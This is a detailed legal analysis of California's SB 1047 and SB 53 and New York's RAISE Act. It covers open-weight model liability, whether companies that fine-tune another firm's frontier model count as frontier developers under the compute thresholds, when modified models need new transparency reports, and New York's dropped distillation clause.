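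A truck is a better comparison. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a July 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, points out that a truck full of fertiliser and diesel fuel becomes a bomb, and that the truck matters to the result. People accept this risk because trucks are so useful. Similarly, a model that finds weaknesses in computer systems can help defenders as well as attackers, and might well do more good than harm. The article describes it as unclear whether a developer could use that as a defence.

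Mowshowitz thought a model's benefits would count, because reasonable care involves weighing costs against benefits. Courts usually approach negligence that way, and SB 1047's list of factors did not forbid it. But every factor on the list concerned how the developer had managed risk, and none mentioned the good a model might do. A developer with a useful but dangerous model would have had to persuade a court to consider its usefulness even though the legislature had left that off the list.

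### Would companies have stopped publishing weights?

In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren made the more basic objection that an original developer liable for downstream misuse of its technology would naturally stop releasing open models. This would hurt small companies, she wrote, because they use advanced models that only large companies can afford to train. Wiener replied to her point about the kill switch but not to this objection.

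According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he did respond to the open-source community elsewhere, citing the $10 million fine-tuning threshold and the limiting of key requirements to models "controlled by the developer." The first concession protected people who modify models, and the second spared developers the impossible task of controlling copies they had given away. Neither changed the developer's position in the $3,000 case, because the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model was not limited to models the developer controlled.

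The newsletter Understanding AI argued that SB 1047 might leave Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, with no way to comply except keeping its weights private. Meta could train a model to refuse dangerous requests but could not stop others from undoing that training. The newsletter expected cautious lawyers to advise against releasing the weights, even if a court might eventually side with Meta. The concern was about future models, because the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released that July, was trained with 3.8×10^25 operations, well short of the threshold.

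This is also why a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, described the bill as a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. The bill would not have affected existing models, but new ones would have grown past the threshold. The signatories also feared the bill would harm safety research, much of which depends on examining a model's weights.

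Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might stop some developers from releasing their model weights. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," he told Understanding AI. In his view, if a company cannot release a model without negligently enabling a catastrophe, its plan is at fault and the law is right to prevent the release. Brookings also concluded that the bill would make open releases harder if a jury found it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions.

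The amendments softened this objection but did not remove it. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed them as "window dressing", according to SC Media. That is unfair to the changes in the shutdown rule and the standard of care, but more accurate about releasing weights. The remaining disagreement, which redrafting the definitions could not have settled, was about how dangerous future models would be and whether the benefits of publishing them justified the risk.

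Li's fears for universities also depend on this question. SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on a professor who downloaded a model and fine-tuned it on an ordinary budget, but the professor would have had less to study if companies had published fewer weights.

Supporters also replied that existing law already held careless developers responsible. Wiener told the investors that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, large or small, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability was narrower than he suggested. Most software comes with a contract, and California courts often bar negligence claims between the parties to a contract when the loss is purely financial.

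That limit would matter less in the grid attack, where many victims would have no contract with the company and some might suffer physical harm. But Wiener also understated in his reply what the bill would have added. As Mowshowitz acknowledged, published protocols and audits would have made carelessness easier to prove, and the Attorney General would have had clear authority to sue. Even under the same standard of care, a company that published weights would have been more likely to have to defend that decision in court.

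## Does a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model become a frontier developer?

A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer unless its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no equivalent of SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold. The answer depends on how two of their definitions are read together, and commentators have reached opposite conclusions. No court or agency appears to have ruled on the question as of early December 2026.

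### The two definitions

Both laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many kinds of task. Both laws also include a rule for counting the operations. In SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, the total includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

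A person is a frontier developer only if that person has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet "the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. New York's wording, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), differs only in its numbering.

The counting rule is easy to apply when one company does all the training. If a company uses 6×10^25 operations on the original run and 5×10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the company is a frontier developer. Without the rule, it could have argued that neither stage reached the threshold. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law-firm briefing, also says that training after the main run can push a model over the threshold.

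The counting rule is hard to apply when one company trains the base model and another fine-tunes it. The rule refers to "the developer", which both laws define only as part of longer terms, and to "a preceding foundation model", which anyone could have trained.

### The argument for counting the base model's compute

On one reading, a company that modifies a model must count the compute used to train the base model as its own. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asked whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must do this, and answered that the statute "seems to say yes".

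His example was Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, Curl wrote, it might technically qualify as a frontier developer, even though its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. Because Airbnb's revenue is far above $500 million, it would then be a large frontier developer and could face civil penalties.

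Curl did not set out the argument step by step, but it would run roughly as follows:

1. The counting rule includes the original training run, so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is also a frontier model.
2. The rule treats fine-tuning as part of training, so a company that fine-tunes the copy has trained a frontier model.
3. The definition of a frontier developer borrows its compute test from the definition of a frontier model, and the counting rule comes with it. The original run therefore counts towards what the company has "used".

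The third step is the weak one, and Curl's article does not discuss the words "the person has used".

Curl's argument about the consequences of ignoring the base model's compute was stronger. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with personalities, could then avoid SB 53 by fine-tuning open-weight models. He thought they would be offering capabilities at or near the frontier with little oversight. He suggested a compromise that would cover such companies but not Airbnb.

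Requiring a report from every company that modifies a model could also produce a lot of duplication. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of a project's compute "upstream of the final system". But it observes that two models made from the same base may differ by only a little fine-tuning and will often behave alike, and that imposing the same requirements on both may be impractical. It suggests that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or whole families of models.

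### The argument for counting only the modifier's own compute

*More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, took the opposite view before the bill's final passage. Its author argued that the bill applied only to developers that had trained a model and had themselves used at least 10^26 operations, and that companies fine-tuning someone else's model had no obligations. On this reading, a company with more than $500 million in revenue could avoid the law's obligations by licensing a base model and customising it. The author expected most large companies to end up using frontier models this way, and predicted that California would then try to regulate them too.

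A reader commenting on the post objected, "That might be the intent, but I don't see it reflected" in the bill's language. The reader quoted the counting rule and asked why the compute for the original training run would not be included when someone fine-tunes a model.

A changed model can be a frontier model even when the company that changed it did too little to be a frontier developer. The reader was right that the model's total compute includes the original run, whoever paid for it. But the post relied on the definition of a frontier developer, which the reader's comment did not address.

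The best textual argument for the inherited reading is that the developer definition refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the counting rule. Even so, the person must have *used* the computing power, and Alibaba used the computing power to train the model that Airbnb uses. "Intends to use" fits even less well, since nobody can intend to use computing power that another company has already used.

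A change in the drafting also supports the own-compute reading. The version quoted in the newsletter defined a frontier developer as someone who had trained "a foundation model" and had used at least 10^26 operations to do it, so the threshold came only from the words about the person's own use. The enacted definition refers to "a frontier model", which already includes the threshold. If a modifier automatically inherited the base model's compute, the words "has used" would now add nothing, and courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. "Intends to use" would still add something, because it covers a company that has started a very large run but not yet finished it.

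The definition of a large frontier developer is another clue, because it adds the revenue of a company's affiliates to the company's own. The drafters evidently knew how to combine figures from different companies, but they did not do so for compute, even between a parent and its subsidiary.

Legislators in California and New York also had precedents for a rule about companies that modify existing models. Senator Wiener's SB 1047 included a fine-tuning threshold, which he dropped from his later bill, SB 53. Colorado's SB 205, a law on discrimination by AI systems, extended developers' duties to those who intentionally and substantially modify a system, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*. California and New York instead used compute and revenue to define who is covered.

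### Who would the inherited reading bring in?

Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described SB 53 as a transparency requirement for "the largest AI companies". In its findings, the legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The inherited reading would extend the law well beyond the largest companies.

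Suppose a student downloads an open-weight frontier model, spends $83 fine-tuning it to write poetry and posts the result. The student would be a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report, though the Attorney General could not seek a penalty if they didn't. New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research. As Cooley notes, SB 53 has no comparable exemption, so a California professor who did the same thing would be treated the same way as the student.

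The newsletter cited a count of about 9,100 American companies with 2024 sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them that fine-tuned a frontier model, even for an internal help desk, would become a large frontier developer and have to publish a safety framework.

Some of these companies might also argue that their model isn't a frontier model, because a frontier model must be a foundation model, and a foundation model must be "designed for generality of output". Airbnb, for example, could argue that it designed its version to answer questions about bookings and refunds. The argument would be stronger if fine-tuning had removed the model's other abilities. Fine-tuning usually leaves them in place, and a customer-service model that can still write software and discuss chemistry looks much like the general-purpose model it came from. Neither law specifies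 whose purpose matters, the original designer's or the modifier's.

The own-compute reading is the better account of who is a frontier developer because it gives effect to the words "the person has used" and keeps the law close to its stated targets. A court worried about the loophole that Curl describes could still disagree.

### Seven cases

The table assumes every changed model is still a foundation model. "Inherited" means the base model's compute counts towards the modifier's total, and "own compute" means it does not.

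| Base model's compute | Modifier's own training | Is the changed model a frontier model? | Is the modifier a frontier developer? (inherited) | Is the modifier a frontier developer? (own compute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^26 | 10^23 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2×10^26 | 5×10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3×10^25 | 8×10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9.9×10^25 | 2×10^24 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
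| 3×10^26, trained by a rival | 5×10^24, by an existing frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of a model it trained earlier |
| Undisclosed | 5×10^24 | Unknown | Unknown | No |

At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, a fine-tuning run of 10^23 operations costs about $139,000, which a large company might spend on a customer-service project without consulting a lawyer. A run of 5×10^25 operations costs about $69 million, and hardly anyone would call it a light adaptation. SB 1047 would have made the company doing that run a developer, but on the own-compute reading of SB 53, the company has used only half the threshold amount of compute.

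The inherited reading gives a strange result for the base model trained with 9.9×10^25 operations. The modifier becomes a frontier developer by adding about 2 percent of the computation, which brings the total to 1.01×10^26, while the company that did the other 98 percent is not one because it stayed just below the threshold. On either reading, the modifier's work does not change the original company's status.

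If the modifier uses 1.1×10^26 operations of its own, the dispute doesn't affect the result. The modifier passes the threshold even if the base model's compute is not counted, so starting from someone else's weights makes no difference.

An existing frontier developer that modifies a rival's open-weight model might have to publish a transparency report on its version, while a company that has never trained a frontier model would not have to publish one for the same changes. The definition of a frontier developer covers a person who has trained a frontier model, and it does not limit that status to the model that person trained. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and this wording does not require the developer to have trained the original.

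### What if several companies, or the original developer, do the fine-tuning?

The counting rule is harder to apply when several companies have trained a model in turn. Suppose company A trains a base model with 5×10^25 operations, company B adds 4×10^25, and company C adds 2×10^25. The full total is 1.1×10^26. But if "the developer" means only C, B's work doesn't count, because it is neither part of the original training run nor a modification that the developer applied. The total is then 7×10^25, and C's model is not a frontier model.

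The full total is probably correct, because the basic definition is based on the computing power used to train the model, and the counting rule lists what the figure "shall include" without excluding anything else. Whichever total a court used, none of the three companies would be a frontier developer on the own-compute reading.

Hosted fine-tuning makes it unclear who "used" the computing power. When an insurer fine-tunes a model through an AI company's service, the insurer orders and pays for the run, but the AI company operates the chips. The answer cannot depend on who owns the chips, since many AI developers rent theirs from cloud companies. On the own-compute reading, this makes no practical difference for an ordinary fine-tune, because the insurer's share is far below 10^26 operations even if all of the new training counts as its own.

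### A frontier model without a frontier developer

The own-compute reading has the awkward consequence that a frontier model can have no frontier developer. In the earlier example, one company trains a base model with 3×10^25 operations, and a modifier spends about $111 million adding 8×10^25. The finished model has 1.1×10^26 operations behind it and is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer because each used too little compute on its own.

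Unless one of the companies involved has trained another frontier model, no one has to publish a transparency report or framework covering the finished model, or report a critical safety incident involving it, because these duties fall on frontier developers. Strictly speaking, the model also cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" under either law, because both define that as a risk arising from a frontier developer's activities.

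California could still learn about an accident, but it would be relying on someone outside the two companies to notice and report it. The state's Office of Emergency Services must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and some incidents qualify no matter who developed the model, such as a loss of control of a frontier model that causes a death.

A smaller version of this gap appears when the base model is itself above the threshold. A company that trained its model with 2×10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report when it releases the model. If someone else then fine-tunes a copy and offers it to the public, they owe nothing under the own-compute reading, and the original developer is not deploying the changed version. The public would then have a report on the original model but not on the version people were using. Latham & Watkins, a law firm,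 says that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not impose downstream liability on developers.

This may become more common as more base models pass the threshold. A legal alert on JD Supra cites a projection that around 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Companies could also create the gap on purpose. Two of them might agree that one will train a model with 9×10^25 operations and the other will continue training it with another 9×10^25, each spending about $125 million. The model's total training compute would be well above the threshold, though neither company would have exceeded it alone.

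New York could treat the two companies as one person that used 1.8×10^26 operations, because its definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's definitions don't include "person", so California's Attorney General would have to rely on other arguments, perhaps that the first company had "initiated the training of" the finished model and intended all along that the total should exceed the threshold. Neither state's wording clearly covers a modifier that downloads weights from a company it has never dealt with.

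### When nobody outside knows the base model's compute

Curl points out that Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen. Companies that build on Qwen, and regulators, may therefore be unable to tell whether the base model passed 10^26 operations. Few companies had publicly disclosed exceeding the threshold when SB 53 became law, according to the alert on JD Supra.

On the inherited reading, a modifier's legal status would depend on this missing number. Neither definition requires a company to know that its model is a frontier model, so Airbnb could become a frontier developer with no way to find out. On the own-compute reading, the missing number affects only whether the model counts as a frontier model, and Airbnb would know its own status from its computing bills.

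Another reason to prefer the own-compute reading is that, under SB 53, updated definitions should aim to let companies know their status before training and let outsiders verify it. It would be odd to read the current definitions in a way that allows neither.

A company that adapts a downloaded model can sometimes estimate whether the original is a frontier model. It can count the model's weights and use the six-operations rule of thumb to work out how much training text would take the model to the threshold. For a model that uses 32 billion weights, the answer is about 520 trillion tokens. Developers usually report using far less, so the company can be fairly confident that a model of that size is not a frontier model.

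A model that uses 400 billion weights would reach the threshold at about 42 trillion tokens, and a company would need to know much more before ruling that out. Reinforcement learning adds uncertainty because the model generates much of its training material, and the developer may not publish how much. So the estimate is most helpful for small models, which are the least likely to be near the threshold.

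### What lawyers and officials have said

Most law firms have described the definitions without taking a side. Davis Wright Tremaine comes closest to the reading that counts only a company's own compute. It advises an organisation to ask whether "its current training of Frontier Models" exceeds the threshold or is intended to exceed it. It also says that companies that "only use, deploy, license, host, or build applications on top of" other people's models are not frontier developers. A company that adjusts a model's weights does more than that, so this exclusion does not settle whether it is a frontier developer.

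Cooley more cautiously advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to assess whether doing so makes them subject to the New York law, but does not say whether it does.

Other summaries leave out the words that matter most. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the count as including modifications "applied to the model" but doesn't mention who applies them. Davis Polk does much the same for New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* refers to "cumulative compute" and describes frontier developers as entities that trained a high-compute model, but omits how much compute the entity itself must have used. Someone who read only these summaries might well adopt the inherited reading, but none of them applies the definition to a company that fine-tunes another's model.

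The legislative record slightly supports the opposite view. *SB 53* (2025), an 11 September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, repeats the words "the person has used" but omits the counting rule from its summary of the definitions. It describes the main targets as developers "who harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power" and have more than $500 million in revenue. A hotel chain with a $139,000 fine-tuning budget does not fit that description. This is modest evidence, though, because the committee was summarising the bill and probably was not thinking about modifiers.

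No California agency has general power to settle this question by regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but the legislature removed that power, and the Department of Technology can only make recommendations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, still listed which companies such policies should cover among the choices facing California as it implements the law. The first binding answer in California may come from a lawsuit against a large company.

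New York could move sooner, because its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and could explain how it will count compute. Davis Polk advises companies to watch for such rules. The department must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. If a company that has only fine-tuned others' models appears on the list, its lawyers will at least have thought it too risky to ignore the reading under which a fine-tuner inherits the original model's compute.

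## When does a changed model need a new transparency report, and from whom?

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

A smaller frontier developer's report needs only the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its safety framework. Either can put this information in a system card, which many developers already publish with a new model.

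"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company therefore doesn't need a transparency report for a version that only its own staff use, or for one that it gives outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it.

A developer still needs a new report for a substantially changed model, even if it calls the model a version of an old one. In a data disclosure attached to its first California framework, xAI (2025) gave September 2024 as the approximate start of training for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast. These could be four separate models or several versions of one. If xAI released them today, it could skip a report only for a version whose changes were not substantial.

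### Who decides what is substantial?

Neither law defines "substantially modified", but a large frontier developer's framework must cover how the company "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to need a report. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) takes this to mean that the company must define the phrase. California requires the framework to cover how the company "approaches" this decision. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter and requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles it. Smaller frontier developers must publish reports but not frameworks, so they don't have to explain how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified.

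A company that writes its own test for when a changed model needs a new report has an incentive to make that test hard to meet. But both laws require the company to follow its published framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The reporting duty applies to "a substantially modified version", whether or not the developer considers the modification substantial. An attorney general could therefore argue that a release needed a report even though it didn't meet the company's own test for substantial modification. The company would reply that the legislature left the judgement to developers by asking them to explain how they make it. A court would probably respect a reasonable published test, but not one that almost no change could meet.

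The phrase is also separate from "material modifications" in the rule for counting training compute. A small fine-tuning run adds to a model's total compute whether or not the resulting model differs enough to need a new report.

### What the developers' frameworks count

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) contains the clearest test for whether a change is substantial. Google fully assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before first releasing it to outsiders. It considers a later version substantially changed only if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. To check this, Google examines versions of the model after each round of further training, looking at their origin, size, types of input and output, and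 benchmark scores.

In the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published on 8 April 2026, Meta promises a report for a model trained from scratch and for a significant update that involves a "substantial increase in computing resources" or crosses one of the company's risk thresholds. It also promises one when significant changes, such as "new tools, scaffolding, or workflows", materially increase a model's abilities in a risk area. Scaffolding is software that lets a model work through a task in many steps.

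Both companies compare a new version with the last one they assessed or reported on, which may not be the previous release. Suppose a model took 2×10^26 operations to train, and its developer releases ten updates that each add 10^25. Each update adds 5 percent or less to the total so far, but together they add half as much compute as the original training. A company that compared each update only with the one before might never publish another report. Neither state's law specifies which earlier version to compare against.

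OpenAI and xAI are less clear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, is the company's framework for SB 53 but contains no test for "substantially modified". Its main rule on updating reports covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI will update a model's report under this rule if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for example because further training has changed the model's capabilities. Californians may also benefit, since companies often offer the same model in California and the EU.

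OpenAI also plans to consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if it expects to release a more capable model within a month. Neither California nor New York law exempts models that are about to be replaced, so OpenAI could not rely on its one-month rule to skip a report on a substantially modified version.

In its revised framework of 30 June, xAI (2026) lists events that may lead it to run smaller evaluations and consider whether a report needs updating. They include "the release of an updated model", a serious incident and riskier connections to xAI's other systems. The wording closely resembles OpenAI's. Neither company explains which updates are substantial enough to require a report, nor did xAI's first framework. Both could argue that their lists describe an "approach", which is all California requires.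 That argument will be harder to make in New York, where the framework must go into detail from January 2027.

Anthropic published its framework on 19 December 2025, the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic also proposed a federal law that would require developers to publish system cards, "updated if models are substantially modified". The proposal as summarised there does not define "substantially modified", and neither do the state laws.

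*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. A company can publish such a policy voluntarily, even if it is not a large frontier developer and does not have to explain when a modification is substantial.

### The tests applied to five changes

The table applies Google's test and Meta's list to changes that a company might make to a frontier model it has already released.

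| Change | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Much more training, with little gain in ability | Not substantial | New report |
| A little more training, with a large gain in finding software flaws | Substantial if it could undermine the case for accepting the risk | New report if the gain is material in a risk area |
| A new tool for running code, with the same weights | Depends on whether the tool gives the model new capabilities | New report if the tool materially increases ability in a risk area |
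| Removal of the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests | Probably not substantial | Updated report if the risk assessment changes materially |
| Publication of the weights, without changing them | Not substantial | Updated report |

Google's test works poorly for models whose safeguards have been removed. A model that stops refusing to help with cyberattacks may be no more capable than before, so it could fail the first condition even though it is much more dangerous to release. Google could answer that the model now performs better on dangerous tasks, but that stretches the ordinary meaning of "performance". The statutory phrase isn't limited to gains in ability, and a court could well find that such a version was substantially modified.

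Publishing a model's weights can greatly increase the risk it poses, since outsiders can then remove the safeguards, but a model with the same weights is hard to describe as "modified". Meta's promise to update its report when it publishes weights probably goes further than either law requires.

Meta has also published a separate report for a change in how a model runs. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a reasoning model, built on Muse Spark, that coordinates several AI agents while it answers. Meta tested this model for chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, and published the report even though it concluded that the model stayed at the same risk thresholds as Muse Spark.

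Google's test and Meta's list give no figures for how much compute or how large a gain is enough. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly found that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. A numerical test would be easier to check, but a company could stop just short of the number, as it can with the 10^26 threshold.

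### Disputes over releases

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. According to Fortune (2026), the company said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, its own safety policy. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

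OpenAI had published a safety report for the model, and the dispute was over whether the company had followed its own policy, not whether the model was new or modified. A dispute over a modified model could easily take the same course. If a company has a vague test for what counts as a substantial change, it can defend a missing report by explaining afterwards what the test meant.

In an earlier case, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had violated its August 2025 safety policy by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. The report appeared the week Newsom signed SB 53, before the law applied. Today xAI would also have to decide whether such a model was new, substantially modified or neither, and its frameworks contain no test for this.

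Outsiders may never learn that a company has decided an update is too small to report. A large frontier developer must publish its method for making such decisions, but neither law requires it to announce individual ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a particular problem for unreported updates, because a report might have aroused suspicion.

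### When a stranger changes the model

The newsletter post *More on SB 53* asked whether the original developer would have to report on modifications by others. The developer might not know about them, and a person who modifies an open-weight model might be anonymous or refuse to cooperate. The post argued that the bill still appeared to expose the developer to fines, and proposed adding a sentence to rule this out. The legislature did not add one to the section on transparency reports, and New York's version does not have one either.

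Even without that sentence, the objection is weak. The rule is that "a frontier developer shall" publish a report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a modified version. The natural reading is that the developer that deploys the version must report. When a stranger downloads a model, fine-tunes it and posts the result, the stranger, not the original developer, makes the new version available. The deadline supports this reading, because a company cannot publish a report before a release it knows nothing about.

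The original developer deployed its model by publishing the weights, because "deploy" includes making a model available for modification. But it made only the original version available, and it had to report on that version at the time. If the developer later offered the stranger's version through its own service, it would be deploying a modified version itself and would need a report if the change was substantial.

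It is harder to say whether a developer needs a new report when a customer fine-tunes its model on the developer's machines. If an insurer fine-tunes a model on its old letters, the developer has arguably made a modified version available to a third party. The exception for outsiders who are developing or evaluating the model probably doesn't apply, because the insurer mainly wants to answer letters. The insurer's fine-tuning is unlikely to count as a substantial modification, but fine-tuning that removed the model's refusals might. A developer could reduce the problem by testing what customers can do with its fine-tuning service and covering the service in the original model's report.

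The original developer may also have to consider changes that outsiders might make to the model before it publishes the weights. Both laws define catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable and material risk that a company's deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. If a company can foresee that people will remove the safeguards and use the model in attacks, it probably has to include that risk in its assessment.

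The duty to report incidents may extend further than the duty to publish transparency reports. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", wording that does not depend on who deployed the version involved. If a lightly changed copy of an open-weight model contributed to a disaster, a regulator could argue that the incident pertained to the original developer's model. The developer could at least comply with such a duty, because California's deadline runs from when it discovers the incident and New York's from when it has enough facts to believe one has occurred.

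### What the modifier owes

If only a modifier's own training compute counts, someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model on an ordinary budget owes no report, however much the model has changed. If the base model's compute also counts, the modifier's duties depend on its revenue and on whether it offers the changed model to others.

| Modifier | If only its own compute counts | If it inherits the base model's compute |
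|---|---|---|
| A student who posts a fine-tuned model | Nothing | A short report if the model is new or substantially modified; incident reports |
| A retailer with $2 billion in revenue that offers the model to customers | Nothing | A full report on the same condition; incident reports; a safety framework; in New York, a disclosure statement and a share of the office's costs |
| The same retailer, using the model only for its own staff | Nothing | The same duties except the transparency report |
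| A large frontier developer that changes a rival's open-weight model and releases it | A full report if the model is new or substantially modified | The same |

Even if the base model's compute counts as the student's, the student may not need to publish a report. After $83 of training on poetry, the model is arguably neither new nor substantially modified. A regulator might answer that it is new because the student has never released it before. But then anyone releasing a modified version of someone else's model for the first time would need a report, even after a trivial change, and the word "substantially" would not limit when first-time modifiers must report.

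The retailer in the third row would still have to send the authorities summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model internally. That requirement would be a poor fit for a retailer running a help desk for its staff.

### New York's clauses on responsibility and ownership

Under New York's act, a large frontier developer can still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. If a third party fine-tuned the developer's model to help with cyberattacks, the developer could blame the third party. The clause gives the third party no new duties and doesn't guarantee that the argument will succeed.

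It would also be of little use against the act's main penalties. The Attorney General can seek these when a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. None of these violations requires harm, so a company that omitted a report could not excuse itself by pointing to what a stranger did later. The clause matters more in a lawsuit for damages. The act creates no private right to sue, but it preserves existing rights under other laws, and a company sued under those laws could still argue that somebody else caused the injury.

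Another clause requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement with the state whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred", even if the usual two years have not passed. Selling a model to another company would trigger this requirement. Publishing weights under a licence normally would not, because a licence lets people use the model without owning it, and fine-tuning does not by itself transfer ownership either.

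The statement mainly identifies the company, its addresses, major owners and contacts. The listed items do not include the company's models or how it has changed them, though the office can require more information. The clause also doesn't require every buyer to file a statement. If the law counts only a company's own compute, a bank that bought a frontier model but had never trained one would not be a frontier developer. The bank could run the model in New York without filing a statement, while the seller would have to renew its own if it remained a large frontier developer.

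## Why did New York cover distilled models and then drop them?

Distilling a frontier model takes far less compute than training one, so a law that defines frontier models only by compute will usually not cover the distilled model. In 2025 New York's legislature tried to close that gap by treating some distilled models as frontier models. Governor Hochul and the legislature dropped the clause in March 2026, when they replaced the whole act with one based on California's, which had never had such a clause.

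Distillation is not a marginal practice. American developers such as OpenAI have accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of distilling their models.

### How the clause changed

In distillation, engineers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), Senator Andrew Gounardes's bill of March 2025, defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The second was any model distilled from a model of the first kind, however little the student cost.

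Lawmakers amended the bill twice before they passed it in June. The first amended version in the New York State Senate did not change the distillation clause, and the second added a $5 million minimum to it.

| Text | Which distilled models were frontier models? |
|---|---|
| Introduced March 2025 | Any student of a frontier model of the first kind |
| Passed June 2025 | The same, if the student's compute cost exceeded $5 million |
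| Replacement signed March 2026 | No special rule; the student needs more than 10^26 operations, like any other model |

Even specialists have confused these versions. A commenter on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a LessWrong post about the bill, could not find the $5 million floor in the text on the Senate's website. Cooley describes the original law as covering any distilled model and requiring annual audits, which matches an earlier draft but not the text Hochul signed. An article in the National Law Review presents the distillation clause and the new office in the Department of Financial Services as parts of one law, though no version had both.

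### What counted as distillation?

The text that the New York State Senate and Assembly passed defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Each part of that definition excluded some forms of distillation.

In supervised learning, a model learns to reproduce the answers it is given. A company uses this method when it has a frontier model answer a million questions and then trains a small model to give the same answers. If the small model instead writes its own answers and the frontier model only scores them, that is reinforcement learning, so the small model would fall outside the definition even if it learned just as much. Developers often use both methods on one model, and the text did not specify how much of the training had to be supervised.

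The student also had to be smaller than the teacher. The act did not define size, but the number of weights is the obvious measure. By that measure, a company that trained a model with 400 billion weights on the output of one with 300 billion would not have been distilling it. Outsiders who buy access to a model often don't know how many weights it has, so they might not have known whether their own model was smaller.

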